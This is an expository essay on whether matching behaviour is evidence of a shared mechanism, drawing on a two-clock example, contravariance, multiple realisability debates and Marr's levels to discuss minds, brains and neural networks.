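Some scientists recommend a stricter rule, that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive capacity unless the system also has some feature that theory links to that capacity. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, states the rule in terms of probabilities. If a system lacks the feature, learning how it behaves should not change the probability that it has the capacity. Applied to mechanisms, the rule would hold only if a match were exactly as likely with different mechanisms as with a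 shared one. People usually can't justify that assumption, though it may be nearly true for a system built to match another's behaviour.

Nobody can look up the true values of these probabilities. Norton considers Bayes's theorem another general template that has to get its content from facts. Guest and Martin's doubt about the lack of good explanations also applies here, because a researcher needs some idea of what the different mechanisms could be to say how often they would produce a match.

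### Hard tasks and few solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins think that for some tasks, different mechanisms are unlikely to produce matching behaviour. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), they picture all possible settings of a network's connections as points on a landscape, where a point's height represents how well a network with those settings does its task. If the landscape has only one peak, everything that does the task well must be similar. If it has many peaks far apart, which one evolution or training reaches is largely an accident. Their contravariance principle is that harder tasks have fewer and less varied solutions, so any two systems that succeed at a harder task are more likely to be alike.

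Cao and Yamins support it with a version of the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend the truth of successful scientific theories. Networks trained only to sort photographs also predicted activity in monkeys' visual areas, and Cao and Yamins think this would be a wild coincidence if network and brain shared nothing important. They compare it with the discovery of the structure of DNA. If Watson and Crick's model was right, X-ray photographs would very probably show a certain pattern of spots, and if the real structure was very different, they probably wouldn't. Applying Bayes's rule requires these two judgements, that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true and unlikely if it is false.

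But the argument depends on what the alternative to a shared mechanism is. Cao and Yamins point out that there are vastly more ways to get the brain data wrong than right. Similarly, the hands of a clock can stand in 43,200 positions, and only one is right at any given second. A clock that shows the right time is therefore unlikely to be right by luck, but that doesn't tell us whether it runs on a quartz crystal or some other mechanism. A match favours a shared mechanism only if other mechanisms that do the same job would be unlikely to produce it. Cao and Yamins give some evidence of this, since they report that shallower networks, untrained networks and the wrong layers of the right network all predicted the brain data less well. But these are only the alternatives that researchers thought to test.

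The parity machines from the last section show that harder tests can rule out some mechanisms but not others. Longer strings rule out C's table, but no string of any length distinguishes A from B, which keeps four counts although two would be enough.

A newer version of the argument excludes cases like B by assumption. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) acknowledge that the earlier principle was informal and prove theorems about pairs of minimal networks, which roughly means networks with no more units than they need. They distinguish two kinds of similarity between layers, the successive stages in which a network processes its input. Two layers are weakly aligned if a fixed linear formula converts the activity of one into the activity of the other. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, differing at most in scale.

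Their first theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. Under their conditions, the fraction of units in the earlier layer that pair off is at least

m / d

where d is the number of units in that layer of the first network, and m is the smallest number that any network of that design must put to real use there to do the task well enough. Suppose a task needs 90 units. In a layer of 100, at least 90 per cent must have partners in the other network, but in a layer of 1,000 the theorem guarantees only 9 per cent.

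The proof is easiest to picture for a common type of unit whose output stays at zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line, which puts a kink in its response at the threshold. A linear formula can stretch and mix responses, but it can't smooth out a kink, so two networks can match linearly on both sides of the kinks only if the kinks line up. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that alignment "zippers" backwards, meaning that if two minimal networks doing a hard enough task are weakly aligned at the last layer, they are weakly aligned at all the earlier ones too.

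They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable, though they acknowledge that it is not obvious how strongly a correlation between model and brain supports that conclusion. The conclusion goes well beyond the theorems, which compare two networks with a similar layered design and so assume part of the shared mechanism. It is also unknown whether a brain has spare units. Under Moore's theorem, even minimal machines can differ physically, because a gear can store the same state as a bit.

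A hard task may also leave a few solutions that are very unlike each other. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, argues that the number of remaining solutions matters less than how dissimilar they are, and treats the effect of demanding tasks as a question for measurement. A buyer who keeps raising the accuracy she requires of a clock may reject a thousand poor pendulum clocks and end up with one excellent pendulum clock and one quartz clock. She has far fewer solutions than at the start, but the two that remain keep time by very different mechanisms.

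Trained networks show some of this variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions to the same task. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks were trained to switch between rhythms. Every run kept the units for one rhythm largely separate, but the runs differed in how the other rhythms shared units and in how the switching worked. The paper suggests that the task constrained some parts more than others. If so, contravariance may hold for one part of a network but not for another.

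Cao and Yamins accept that evolutionary history can also mislead us. A task might have several very different solutions, but if an ancestor happened to evolve only one of them, all its descendants would share that solution. A biologist who looked only at those animals might conclude that no other solution was possible.

### Inferring other people's minds

People infer mechanisms from behaviour every day, as when they conclude that someone who cries out and pulls a hand off a hot stove is in pain. Philosophers have long worried that this generalises from a single case, since each of us has direct experience of only one mind. Sober's *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000) argues that what matters is whether the cases are related, not how many there are. It compares the inference to drawing balls from one urn to learn about another. If the urns are unrelated, a thousand green balls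 from the first are no evidence about the second, but if they are related, even one ball may be informative.

People share ancestors. Suppose another person and I behave in the same way, and I do so because I have mental state M. A different internal state, A, would produce the behaviour just as well. If we both inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, M need only have evolved once for us both to have it. If the other person has A, at least two evolutionary changes must have occurred. The primatologist Frans de Waal uses this reasoning to argue that we should explain an animal's behaviour by the same mental states as our own, especially when the animal is closely related to us.

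Sober supports this with probabilities. He assumes that a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it, that no outcome is certain or impossible, and that two lines of descent evolve independently after they split. It then follows that

P(I have M | the other has M) > P(I have M | the other has A)

so my having M is evidence that the other person has it. The proof is essentially Reichenbach's argument about common causes, with the ancestor in place of the householder who sets both clocks.

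The evidence is stronger the more faithfully the state passes down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common ancestor was equally likely to have M or A, and each descendant keeps the ancestor's state with probability 0.9. If I have M, the other person has it with probability 0.82. If each descendant keeps the state with probability only 0.6, that figure falls to 0.52, barely above chance.

In Sober's example, M and A would both produce the shared behaviour, so the behaviour alone can't favour either. The evidence comes from knowing what is inside one of the two that behave alike, and that they are related. Similarly, someone who opens one clock and finds a pendulum has good reason to expect a pendulum in another clock from the same workshop.

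The inference from matching behaviour to a shared mental state fails if the behaviour evolved separately in the two lines. Some ants make slaves, as humans have, but the two did not inherit the practice from a common ancestor, so the human motives for it are no guide to what goes on inside an ant. The inference also weakens if we learn that the two individuals use different neural machinery, because the hypothesis that they share a mental state then requires as many evolutionary changes as the hypothesis that they don't.

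Sober doubts that the argument extends to computers, because we have no ancestors in common with them and have built them to produce certain behaviours. He concludes only that our own case gives us no special reason to attribute mental states to a computer, not that we never should. He also recognises common causes other than ancestry. Pupils of the same teacher, for example, may resemble each other because of what they learned. A language model trained on human writing has, in a sense, learned from people too, but it could have learned to give the answers they give without learning to reach them the same way.

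### When someone selected for the match

A network trained on human answers is likely to match them whatever happens inside it, which is why a match has so little weight in the bottom row of the table. Block's conversation machine is an extreme case. Its programmers chose every reply for being sensible, so the machine's sensible replies are no evidence that it thinks.

Matching behaviour is better evidence of a shared mechanism when nobody selected for that behaviour. Gravity is about 0.3 per cent weaker at the equator than in northern Europe, so a pendulum clock carried from northern Europe to the equator loses about two minutes a day. Clockmakers don't want this error, so if a sealed clock loses the same two minutes on the same journey, it very probably contains a pendulum. The error is stronger evidence of the clock's mechanism than years of correct time at home.

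For the same reason, a network's mistakes can be better evidence than its successes. Cao and Yamins report that networks trained only to classify images correctly also make many of the errors that people and monkeys make, which is some evidence of a shared mechanism. Errors that people don't make, such as mistaking a panda for a gibbon, are evidence against one.

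## What is multiple realisability, and are clocks a case of it?

How strongly matching behaviour supports a shared mechanism depends on how often different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. Multiple realisability, the thesis that physically different systems can share a function or mental state, gives a reason to expect that they sometimes do. Philosophers have argued about the thesis since 1967, but even its leading critics accept it for clocks and watches. The dispute is mostly over whether it also holds for minds.

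### Putnam's octopus

In the 1950s and 1960s, some philosophers held that mental states are brain states in the way that water is H₂O. Hilary Putnam's *The nature of mental states* (1967, reprinted 1975) contains the best-known objection. If pain is one particular physical and chemical state of the brain, Putnam argued, then that state must be possible in the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and impossible in any creature that can't feel pain. It must also occur in any extraterrestrial that feels pain.

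Putnam accepted that evolution might always arrive at the same brain state for pain, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and ended up with almost the same structure. But his opponents claimed that every psychological state is the same brain state in all species that have it, so one exception would refute them. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that there was one, perhaps hunger, which both mammals and octopuses can feel.

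The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument like this:

1. At least some mental kinds are multiply realisable by distinct physical kinds.
2. If a mental kind is multiply realisable by distinct physical kinds, it can't be identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore, at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises. Putnam himself proposed that pain is a functional state, which a creature has because of how its inputs, outputs and internal states are related, whatever it is made of. He wrote that similar behaviour is at least a reason to suspect that two systems have a similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect that they are alike in physical detail. This is close to the lesson of the two clocks, although Putnam still counted matching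 behaviour as some evidence.

The first premise is about what is possible. If a robot or a green Martian could feel pain without our kind of brain state, then pain isn't that brain state, even if no such creature exists. Multiple realisation, unlike multiple realisability, is the claim that different realisers actually exist, so it needs real cases as evidence.

An accurate clock does not need a pendulum if other mechanisms are possible, even if nobody has built them. This was already true in the 1660s, since a quartz crystal would have vibrated just as regularly then. But it was still safe to infer that an accurate clock had a pendulum, because nobody had built a quartz clock. The inference became unsafe only once accurate clocks with other mechanisms existed.

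### Fodor on money

Jerry Fodor extended the argument from minds to the subject matter of every science except basic physics. Many philosophers thought that all these "special sciences", such as economics and psychology, would eventually reduce to physics. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, spells out what that would take. Suppose a special science has a law that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. To reduce it, we must find physical kinds P₁ and P₂ such that

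S₁ ↔ P₁,  S₂ ↔ P₂  and  P₁ → P₂

are all laws. The two with double arrows are called bridge laws, because they link the vocabulary of the special science to that of physics.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the principle in economics that bad money drives out good. A bridge law for it would need a physical description that covers every actual or possible monetary exchange. Some exchanges involve strings of shell beads, others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. A description that covered them all would be a long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or", and Fodor thought it would be an accident on a cosmic scale if physics had any other use for that list.

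Fodor accepted that every monetary exchange is a physical event, a view he called token physicalism, but he denied that these exchanges form a type that physics would recognise. Similarly, each occasion when a clock shows noon is a physical event, but "showing noon" picks out no single physical arrangement. Fodor expected psychology to be like economics, since he thought it entirely possible that nervous systems achieve the same psychological end in many neurological ways. He called this an empirical question.

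Critics reply that a property can be reduced without being the same physical kind in every case. Temperature is a textbook case of successful reduction, yet it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas and something else in a solid or a plasma, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. David Lewis made a similar point about pain in 1969. "There is only one winning lottery number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" seem inconsistent until someone adds that there is one winning number a week. Pain might likewise be one brain state in people and another in molluscs.

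### Jade

In 1992 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim compared pain to jade. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist finds some property in a thousand pieces of jade that all happen to be jadeite, she has learned nothing about whether nephrite has it, so jade is a poor kind for a science to generalise about. Kim argued that pain would be a poor kind too if it had different realisers in people and octopuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that each instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of whatever realises it, and scientists sort things into kinds by their causal powers.

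Kim concluded that each kind of creature should have its own local reduction. Millikan argues similarly in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* that if psychological terms name multiply realised functional properties, then the psychologies of humans, apes, Martians and robots must be different sciences. A researcher who accepts this can't assume that a finding about a neural network holds for people just because both do the same task.

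Fodor replied in 1997 that pain differs from jade if psychologists can find laws that hold for pain whatever realises it. Clocks give some support to each side. If a thousand pendulum clocks all lose two minutes a day at the equator, that is no evidence that a quartz clock will. But a clock that gains ten seconds a day will be a minute fast after six days, whatever is inside it. Kim could fairly answer that this is only arithmetic and doesn't take a science of clocks to discover.

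### Coarse functions and fine mechanisms

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) rejected the claim that minds are in fact multiply realised. They thought the claim was appealing because philosophers describe psychological states coarsely and brain states finely. Anything an octopus does about an injury then counts as the same pain as ours, while small differences between brains count as different kinds of brain state. Bechtel and Mundale argued that psychological states and brain states correspond if we describe both at the same level of detail. They pointed out that neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying monkeys, which works because monkeys and humans share mechanisms for processing what they see.

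Whether octopus and mammal eyes count as alike depends on how finely we describe them. Putnam called the octopus eye virtually identical in structure to a mammal's. Mark Couch (2004) pointed out that octopus and primate eyes have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they also respond to different light and at different speeds.

Memory is another example. Polger (2024) notes in *Multiple Realizability* that people form memories with the hippocampus and bees with mushroom bodies, which are very different structures. But John Bickle (2003) argued that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecular signals to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Ken Aizawa replied that the proteins in that chain, and the DNA that codes for them, differ between species.

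Someone could make Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about the two clocks and say that they have the same function but different mechanisms only if we describe the function coarsely and the mechanism finely. If we describe both coarsely, the clocks share a function, showing the time, and a mechanism, counting a regular event. In a finer description their mechanisms differ, but so do their functions, because only one of the clocks slows down at the equator.

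The complaint does little damage to the clock example. Moving the second hand one step a second, to within a second a day, is a fairly precise function, and a good pendulum clock and a quartz clock can both perform it. The distinction between a pendulum and a crystal isn't fussy either, since repairing them requires different parts.

The evidence is more mixed for brains. Carrie Figdor (2010) noted that neuroscientists use the word "degeneracy" for cases where different structures serve the same cognitive function. They use it partly because brain scans of people doing the same task often show activity in different areas, sometimes even in the same person on different occasions.

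McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that artificial networks are a harder case for Bechtel and Mundale than octopuses. If Bechtel and Mundale described brain areas so coarsely that part of a computer program counted as one, a brain area would be anything that did a certain job, which is the kind of multiply realisable state Putnam was defending.

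### When does a difference count?

Lawrence Shapiro (2000) asked which differences between realisers matter, and used corkscrews as his example. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour do not realise a corkscrew in different ways. A steel one and an aluminium one do not either, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork.

Shapiro then posed a dilemma. If two supposed realisers share the properties that matter for the job, they are not really different realisers. If they don't, they have so little in common that the laws covering both are "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. The rule about clocks that gain ten seconds a day is a law of this kind.

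Carl Gillett answered that Shapiro looks for the realising properties in the same object as the function, whereas scientists explain what a whole does by the properties of its parts. For example, a clock keeps time although none of its wheels keeps time on its own. Aizawa replied with cases in which one difference makes up for another, so very different parts produce exactly the same result.

Pendulum clocks can illustrate Aizawa's reply. If a clock's pendulum takes two seconds for a full swing and its scape wheel has 30 teeth and moves on by one tooth per swing, the wheel turns once a minute. A pendulum a quarter as long takes one second, so its wheel needs 60 teeth to turn once a minute. The two clocks differ in pendulum length and number of teeth, both of which affect timekeeping, yet their wheels turn at the same speed. The quartz clock differs much more, with a far faster beat and a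 counter to compensate for it.

### Polger and Shapiro's four conditions

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Shapiro and Thomas Polger turned the question about relevant differences into a test. They summarise it in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017). Things of types A and B are multiple realisers of some kind if:

1. one system of classification puts them in the same kind;
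2. another system puts them in different kinds;
3. the features that separate them in the second system are among those that put them together in the first;
4. the difference between them in the second system is distinct from the variation within the kind that the first system recognises.

A pendulum clock and a quartz clock are the same kind of thing to a shopper looking for a clock, so they meet the first condition. Polger and Shapiro think an hourglass would fail this condition because it isn't similar enough to a watch.

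The clocks also meet the second condition, because a repairer treats them as different kinds that need different tools and parts.

The third condition holds. The repairer separates the two clocks because one has a pendulum and an escapement and the other has a crystal and a counter. Those parts also enable each clock to keep time, and the shopper counts both as clocks because they keep time.

The fourth depends on how clocks vary simply as clocks. Some gain a little time and others lose a little. If the repairer adjusted both clocks until each lost exactly two seconds a day, they would keep time equally well, but one would still have a pendulum and the other a crystal. The difference in mechanism is therefore more than a difference in how well they keep time.

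The two clocks are a case of multiple realisation, at least in the parts that keep time. Polger and Shapiro conclude the same about digital and analogue watches. If the gears that turn the hour hand are the same in both clocks, they are not a case of it.

Two pendulum clocks that differ only in the colour of their wheels fail the test. A decorator might put them in different kinds, but colour does nothing to keep time, so they don't meet the third condition. Two clocks also fail if they differ only in that one has brass wheels and the other steel. A metallurgist would put them in different kinds, but a wheel only needs to have the right number of teeth and keep its shape, and either metal will do.

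The metal used for the pendulum rod does affect timekeeping. Steel lengthens by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, and brass by about 19 millionths. In a room ten degrees warmer, a clock with a steel rod loses about five seconds a day and one with a brass rod about eight. The difference in metal only makes one clock slightly less accurate than the other. That is ordinary variation between clocks, so this pair fails the fourth condition.

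A well-known experiment on ferrets fails as an example of multiple realisability for a similar reason. Researchers redirected the nerves from young ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could still see. Many philosophers took this to be the same function realised by a different part of the brain. But along with the difference in their brains, the rewired ferrets had much worse sight than normal ones. According to Polger, the part of the brain that had taken over also developed some of the distinctive anatomy of normal visual cortex.

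The test also requires a shared function, and Polger and Shapiro say that matching behaviour doesn't establish one. Two systems may do the same thing in the same circumstances but have different psychological functions behind it. This difficulty is easy to miss with clocks, because everyone knows what they are for.

Polger and Shapiro concluded that multiple realisation exists but is less common than philosophers assume, and that some mental processes are probably identical to brain processes. But their conditions leave room for judgement. Although they denied in a 2012 article that camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects were a case of multiple realisation, they counted them as one in the 2016 book. Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that they had built their account on toy examples such as corkscrews. Living things often maintain a function while the underlying parts change, and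 she suspected that the fourth condition would exclude many of those cases. Umut Baysan complained that they had concentrated on actual realisers and neglected possible ones. Polger and Shapiro answered that claims about what is possible need evidence too, and that the best evidence would be many actual cases.

### Why the argument survives

Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, asked why fifty years of objections had done so little to weaken philosophers' confidence in Putnam's argument. In a standard anthology of 79 essays on the philosophy of mind, they found fewer than six that seriously considered views on which multiple realisation is false, all of them more than 40 years old.

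Their explanation is that people think of the mind as a computer. The same word processor runs on many kinds of machine, so if thinking is computing, it seems obvious that thinking could too. Polger and Shapiro doubt both steps. A process can resemble computing without being computing. For example, digestion turns an input into an output, but we don't consider the stomach a computer.

They also think that the word "abstract" is misleading. A Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer, is an abstract object with unlimited memory, and no physical thing is identical to it. A description of a brain is abstract only because it leaves out detail, and leaving out detail doesn't create more realisers. Calling water "the stuff that fills the oceans", for example, doesn't make it anything other than H₂O. On this view, we know that clocks are multiply realised because people have built both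 kinds, not because "keeps time" is an abstract description.

Polger and Shapiro also use Gresham's law against Fodor. The law originally concerned coins whose metal was supposed to be worth their face value. Coins wear down, and cheats shave metal off the edges, so people spend the light coins and save the heavy ones. The law therefore depends on the physical condition of the money. This is a good objection to the idea that economics can ignore what money is made of, but it doesn't show that bad money must always be bad in the same physical way. Polger and Shapiro accept that the law covers different currencies, which may be enough for Fodor's argument.

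### How much a function demands of its realiser

Rosa Cao, who worked with Yamins on the idea that hard tasks have few solutions, makes a related argument about brains in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). Putnam was confident that different creatures realise the same mental states differently. Cao treats this as an empirical claim and thinks it is much less likely to be true than it seemed in 1967. She argues that a function limits what can perform it, and that more complicated functions set tighter limits. The usual examples of multiple realisability, such as corkscrews and mousetraps, each have one simple purpose, so many different mechanisms can serve it.

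A brain has no such single purpose, and its functions are tangled together. Neurons send all-or-nothing electrical pulses, but they also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the tissue around them. Cells called astrocytes, which biologists once thought only supported neurons, help regulate the connections between neurons. The molecule ATP supplies cells with energy and also acts as a signal. Cao argues that evolution has made the brain's metabolism inseparable from its handling of information, so anything that did everything a brain does might have to be made of much the same materials.

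In a familiar thought experiment, chips with the same inputs and outputs replace the neurons in someone's brain one at a time, and the person goes on talking as before. Cao points out that a neuron also changes itself in ways that affect its later responses, so a chip would have to reproduce those changes too. A computer might in theory simulate the chemistry, but simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computing. People and animals have to react in time, so even a perfect simulation wouldn't do the same job if it were far too slow.

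The two-clock example works easily because the clocks only have to show the same time. Suppose a quartz clock had to match everything a pendulum clock does. It would have to stop when someone tilted it, lose two minutes a day at the equator, slow down in hot weather and fall into step with a similar clock on the same beam. An engineer could add a sensor and software for each of these behaviours, but as the list grew, using a pendulum would become the easiest way to produce them all. The fact that two different clocks can show the same time therefore doesn't prove that something very unlike a brain could do everything a brain does.

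Cao is less sceptical about other realisers for very specific tasks under restricted conditions. She is agnostic or even optimistic about these cases, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter, and she cites networks that recognise objects or speech. The comparison with clocks is therefore most apt when the evidence is a match on one laboratory task, as it usually is. It would be much harder for a different mechanism to match nearly everything a person does.

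Chirimuuta's point about living things is a reason to doubt that the details matter as much as Cao thinks. Cells constantly change, and she compares the patterns that persist to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while air moves through it. If the brain can be described at the level of such patterns, something other than a brain might fit the description too. Cao agrees that such a description would be useful but is less sure that one exists.

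Olivia Guest, who used the two-clock example with Martin, has also since worked on this problem. In *What the Func?*, Guest, Blokpoel and Van Rooij (2026) formally define what "function" might mean in cognitive science, partly to work out how multiple realisability relates to other constraints, such as the brain's metabolism. They conclude that the thesis of multiple realisability need not be vague and can help guide and constrain theories.

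### Does the mechanism still matter to psychology?

Fodor and others used multiple realisability to defend psychology as a science in its own right. Some also concluded that psychologists could ignore the brain, since it is only one of many things that might run the same program. McGrath and Russin think this confuses two kinds of independence. Ontological autonomy means that psychological kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state. Methodological autonomy means that psychologists can and should study the mind without studying what realises it. McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realisability leads to ontological autonomy, given some plausible assumptions, but deny that it leads to methodological autonomy.

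McGrath and Russin's example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a screen. Someone who knows the rules can ignore what the pieces are made of. But it would help someone trying to work out the rules by watching to notice that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they move the same way. The clue is useful even though a set of coconuts wouldn't provide it. McGrath and Russin compare this observer to cognitive scientists, who haven't been given the rules of the mind.

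The insides of a clock could help in the same way. If someone who had never seen a clock opened the pendulum clock and found that the gears turn one hand exactly twelve times for each turn of the other, she would have a good clue that the dial counts one unit in twelfths of another. It wouldn't matter that a digital clock does the same job without those gears.

McGrath and Russin use the distinction against two opposed groups. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks were at best a way of implementing the symbolic processes that psychologists already described, so psychologists could learn little from studying them. McGrath and Russin reply that psychologists' descriptions are rarely complete, so a network that implements one may show how to revise it. For example, if a language model uses grammatical structure, researchers can ask which operations it uses and whether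 it needed them built in or learned them from text.

Bechtel and Mundale argued in the opposite direction, that since neuroscience has plainly helped psychology, mental states can't be multiply realised. McGrath and Russin agree that neuroscience has helped, but say this is no evidence against multiple realisation, just as someone can learn the rules of chess by studying one set even though the game can be played with many different sets.

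They don't claim this settles whether minds are multiply realised. They call deep neural networks the most plausible artificial candidates so far, but add that showing a particular network realises a human ability would take detailed technical work on that network.

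## Does a different mechanism mean a different mind?

Hilary Putnam used multiple realisability to argue that a different mechanism need not mean a different mind, since creatures with very different brains could share a mental state such as pain. In debates about AI, people often use the two-clock example for what looks like the opposite purpose. They point out that a machine that answers like a person may work quite differently inside, and conclude that it doesn't think like a person, or doesn't think at all.

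The two-clock example shows that matching behaviour can come from different mechanisms, but it doesn't show that a different mechanism means a different mind. The quartz clock has no pendulum, yet it tells the time as well as the pendulum clock does. The example would count against someone who said the quartz clock can't really be telling the time because nothing inside it swings.

We can infer that a network doesn't think from the fact that it works differently from a brain only if thinking depends on the mechanism the network lacks. Some properties of a clock do depend on its mechanism. Only the pendulum clock has a part that swings, and only it loses two minutes a day at the equator. Much of the dispute about machine minds is over which mental properties depend on a particular mechanism, as swinging does, and which can be produced by different mechanisms, as telling the time can. The answer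 may differ for adding numbers and feeling pain.

### Functionalism and the problem of grain

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by the material that fills the role. On a simple functionalist account, pain is the state that injury usually causes and that makes a creature wince, lose concentration and want the state to end. On that account, any state of an octopus or a robot that has those causes and effects is pain.

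Functionalism requires more than matching behaviour, because a mental state's role includes its effects on other internal states. Block's conversation machine, which looks up every reply, could count as having a mind for someone who judges only by what it types. Most functionalists would disagree, because it has no internal states that affect one another as a person's beliefs and wishes do.

Functionalists face the problem of grain, which is how closely the roles of two states have to match for them to be the same mental state. One person swears when hurt and another goes quiet, so if we describe pain finely enough, they don't have the same mental state. If we describe it very coarsely, as a state that detects damage and helps to limit it, then a motor that switches itself off when it overheats is in pain. Functionalists want something in between, but functionalism doesn't tell them how detailed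 the description should be.

Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, uses a spring-driven clock to show that one object can fit many descriptions. A physicist could describe its subatomic particles, and someone else could treat it as a thermometer, because the molecules in its metal parts move faster as the room warms. It can also be described as a set of continuously moving wheels, a device that marks off separate seconds or, if it is heavy enough, a doorstop. Schweizer thinks that none of these descriptions is privileged and that people choose among them according to what they want to know.

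Schweizer draws a sceptical conclusion about computation. Multiple realisability is the claim that many physical systems can carry out the same computation, and Schweizer adds that we can also interpret one physical system as carrying out many computations. In 1988 Putnam proved an extreme version of this: every open physical system implements every finite-state machine that takes no input, if we may group the system's physical states however we like. The philosopher John Searle claimed that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running the word processor WordStar. If a system runs a program whenever we can interpret it as doing so, it means very little to say that a machine runs the same program as a mind.

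Many philosophers reply that the physical states must also cause one another in the pattern that the program describes. Schweizer objects that this excludes a legitimate kind of computation, in which a person follows a program with pencil and paper. Each row of symbols is the correct next step, but no row causes the next one, because the person writes them all.

Schweizer's example is less convincing when we consider what would happen if someone changed a digit in the third row. A change made after the person has finished leaves the fourth row as it was, but one made while the person is still working alters the later rows. The person and the paper together have the causal structure that the program describes, but the finished page doesn't. He may be free to call both computations, but anyone asking whether two systems share a mechanism still has good reason to tell them apart.

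### Two ways to add

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis, which let us specify which grain we mean. The usual source for them is *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*. The computational level covers what a system works out and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the problem and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

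The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarises Marr's example of a cash register. The computational level is the theory of addition, which includes rules such as "adding zero changes nothing". The algorithm adds the rightmost digits first and carries if the sum exceeds 9. The implementation is the wires and transistors.

The psychologist and philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn similarly distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Neither kind requires the systems to have the same physical parts.

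Suppose two children add 47 and 38. Ann works in columns, adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing down 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, which makes 85. Ben starts at 47 and counts up 38 times, and he also reaches 85. If neither makes mistakes, they are weakly equivalent because they give the same answers, but not strongly equivalent because they use different procedures. A cash register that carries digits has more in common with Ann than Ben does, at least at Marr's algorithmic level.

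Their teacher could tell who is using which method without looking at their working. For 47 + 380, Ann needs three columns instead of two, while Ben needs 380 steps instead of 38, so he will take about ten times as long. Their mistakes on the original sum would also differ, because Ann gets 75 if she forgets to carry, while Ben is more likely to get 84 or 86 if he loses count.

Strong equivalence also depends on how finely we describe an algorithm. Many machines add in binary, where 47 is 101111, 38 is 100110 and their sum is 1010101. Such a machine works from right to left and carries, as Ann does, but it uses six columns for this sum where she uses two. If it dropped a carry, its answer would be wrong by a power of two, not by ten. The machine uses the same algorithm as Ann if "algorithm" means only adding column by column with carrying, but not if it includes how the digits represent the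 numbers.

For a capacity like addition, a different mechanism does not mean that the capacity is missing. A teacher may want Ben to learn a faster method, and a psychologist would be wrong to describe him as carrying digits, but both would agree that he is adding. A machine could likewise add, or recognise a face, without doing it as people do. "Humanlike" is confusing in this debate because it can mean either doing what people do or doing it the way they do it.

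The levels are also less separate than the three-part scheme suggests. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had proposed four levels and called them only "nearly independent". He wrote that the available hardware affects which mechanisms a system uses. This gives researchers a reason to look at the hardware even if they mainly want to understand the algorithm.

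### Porcelain and mainframes

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) argue that many researchers who say the mind is a computer don't treat it as one. They compare two historical cases of reverse engineering, which means working out how to make something by studying a finished example.

The first is porcelain, which potters in China had been making for centuries before Europeans learned how. European entrepreneurs tried glass, soapstone and animal bones. Florence produced a soft kind of porcelain in about 1575, and the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. A few years later, a Jesuit missionary sent home detailed letters about the Chinese method. A copy of porcelain has to share the material properties of the original, such as whiteness and translucency. Guest and colleagues call this structural equivalence. Each further matching property makes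 it more likely that the copy is porcelain.

The other case is a computer. IBM announced its System/360 range of mainframes in 1964. The Soviet Union wanted to use the range's large software library, and in 1967 it invited six Eastern Bloc countries to join in making compatible machines. The first of these machines, which were known by the Russian initials ES EVM, appeared in 1971. They had to run IBM's programs but could do so with different circuits. American intelligence analysts thought that the instruction logic of one model, the ES-1040, did not come from any Western machine.

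Guest and colleagues define the equivalence that the copy needed as follows. A computer c is functionally equivalent to a target t if every program P that runs on t also runs on c, and

c(P, i) = t(P, i) for every input i.

They add that no general procedure can decide whether two computers meet this condition. Real computers have finite memories, so Moore's theorem would in principle allow a decisive test. But a machine with only 8 kilobytes of memory can be in 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ states, and Moore's limit on the length of the test is almost twice that number.

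Guest and colleagues argue that researchers switch between the two cases as it suits them. If the mind is a computer, it could run on many different mechanisms, so a correlation between a network's activity and a brain's does not show whether the two are alike. Researchers who use correlation with brain data as the test are treating the mind like porcelain. One example they criticise is a 2019 paper by Kubilius and colleagues, who wanted a model to match the brain in its internals as well as its outputs. To show how misleading correlation can be, Guest and colleagues describe two identical laptops whose screens don't correlate at all because their users are doing different things. A laptop and a single-board computer, meanwhile, can show the same video on very different hardware.

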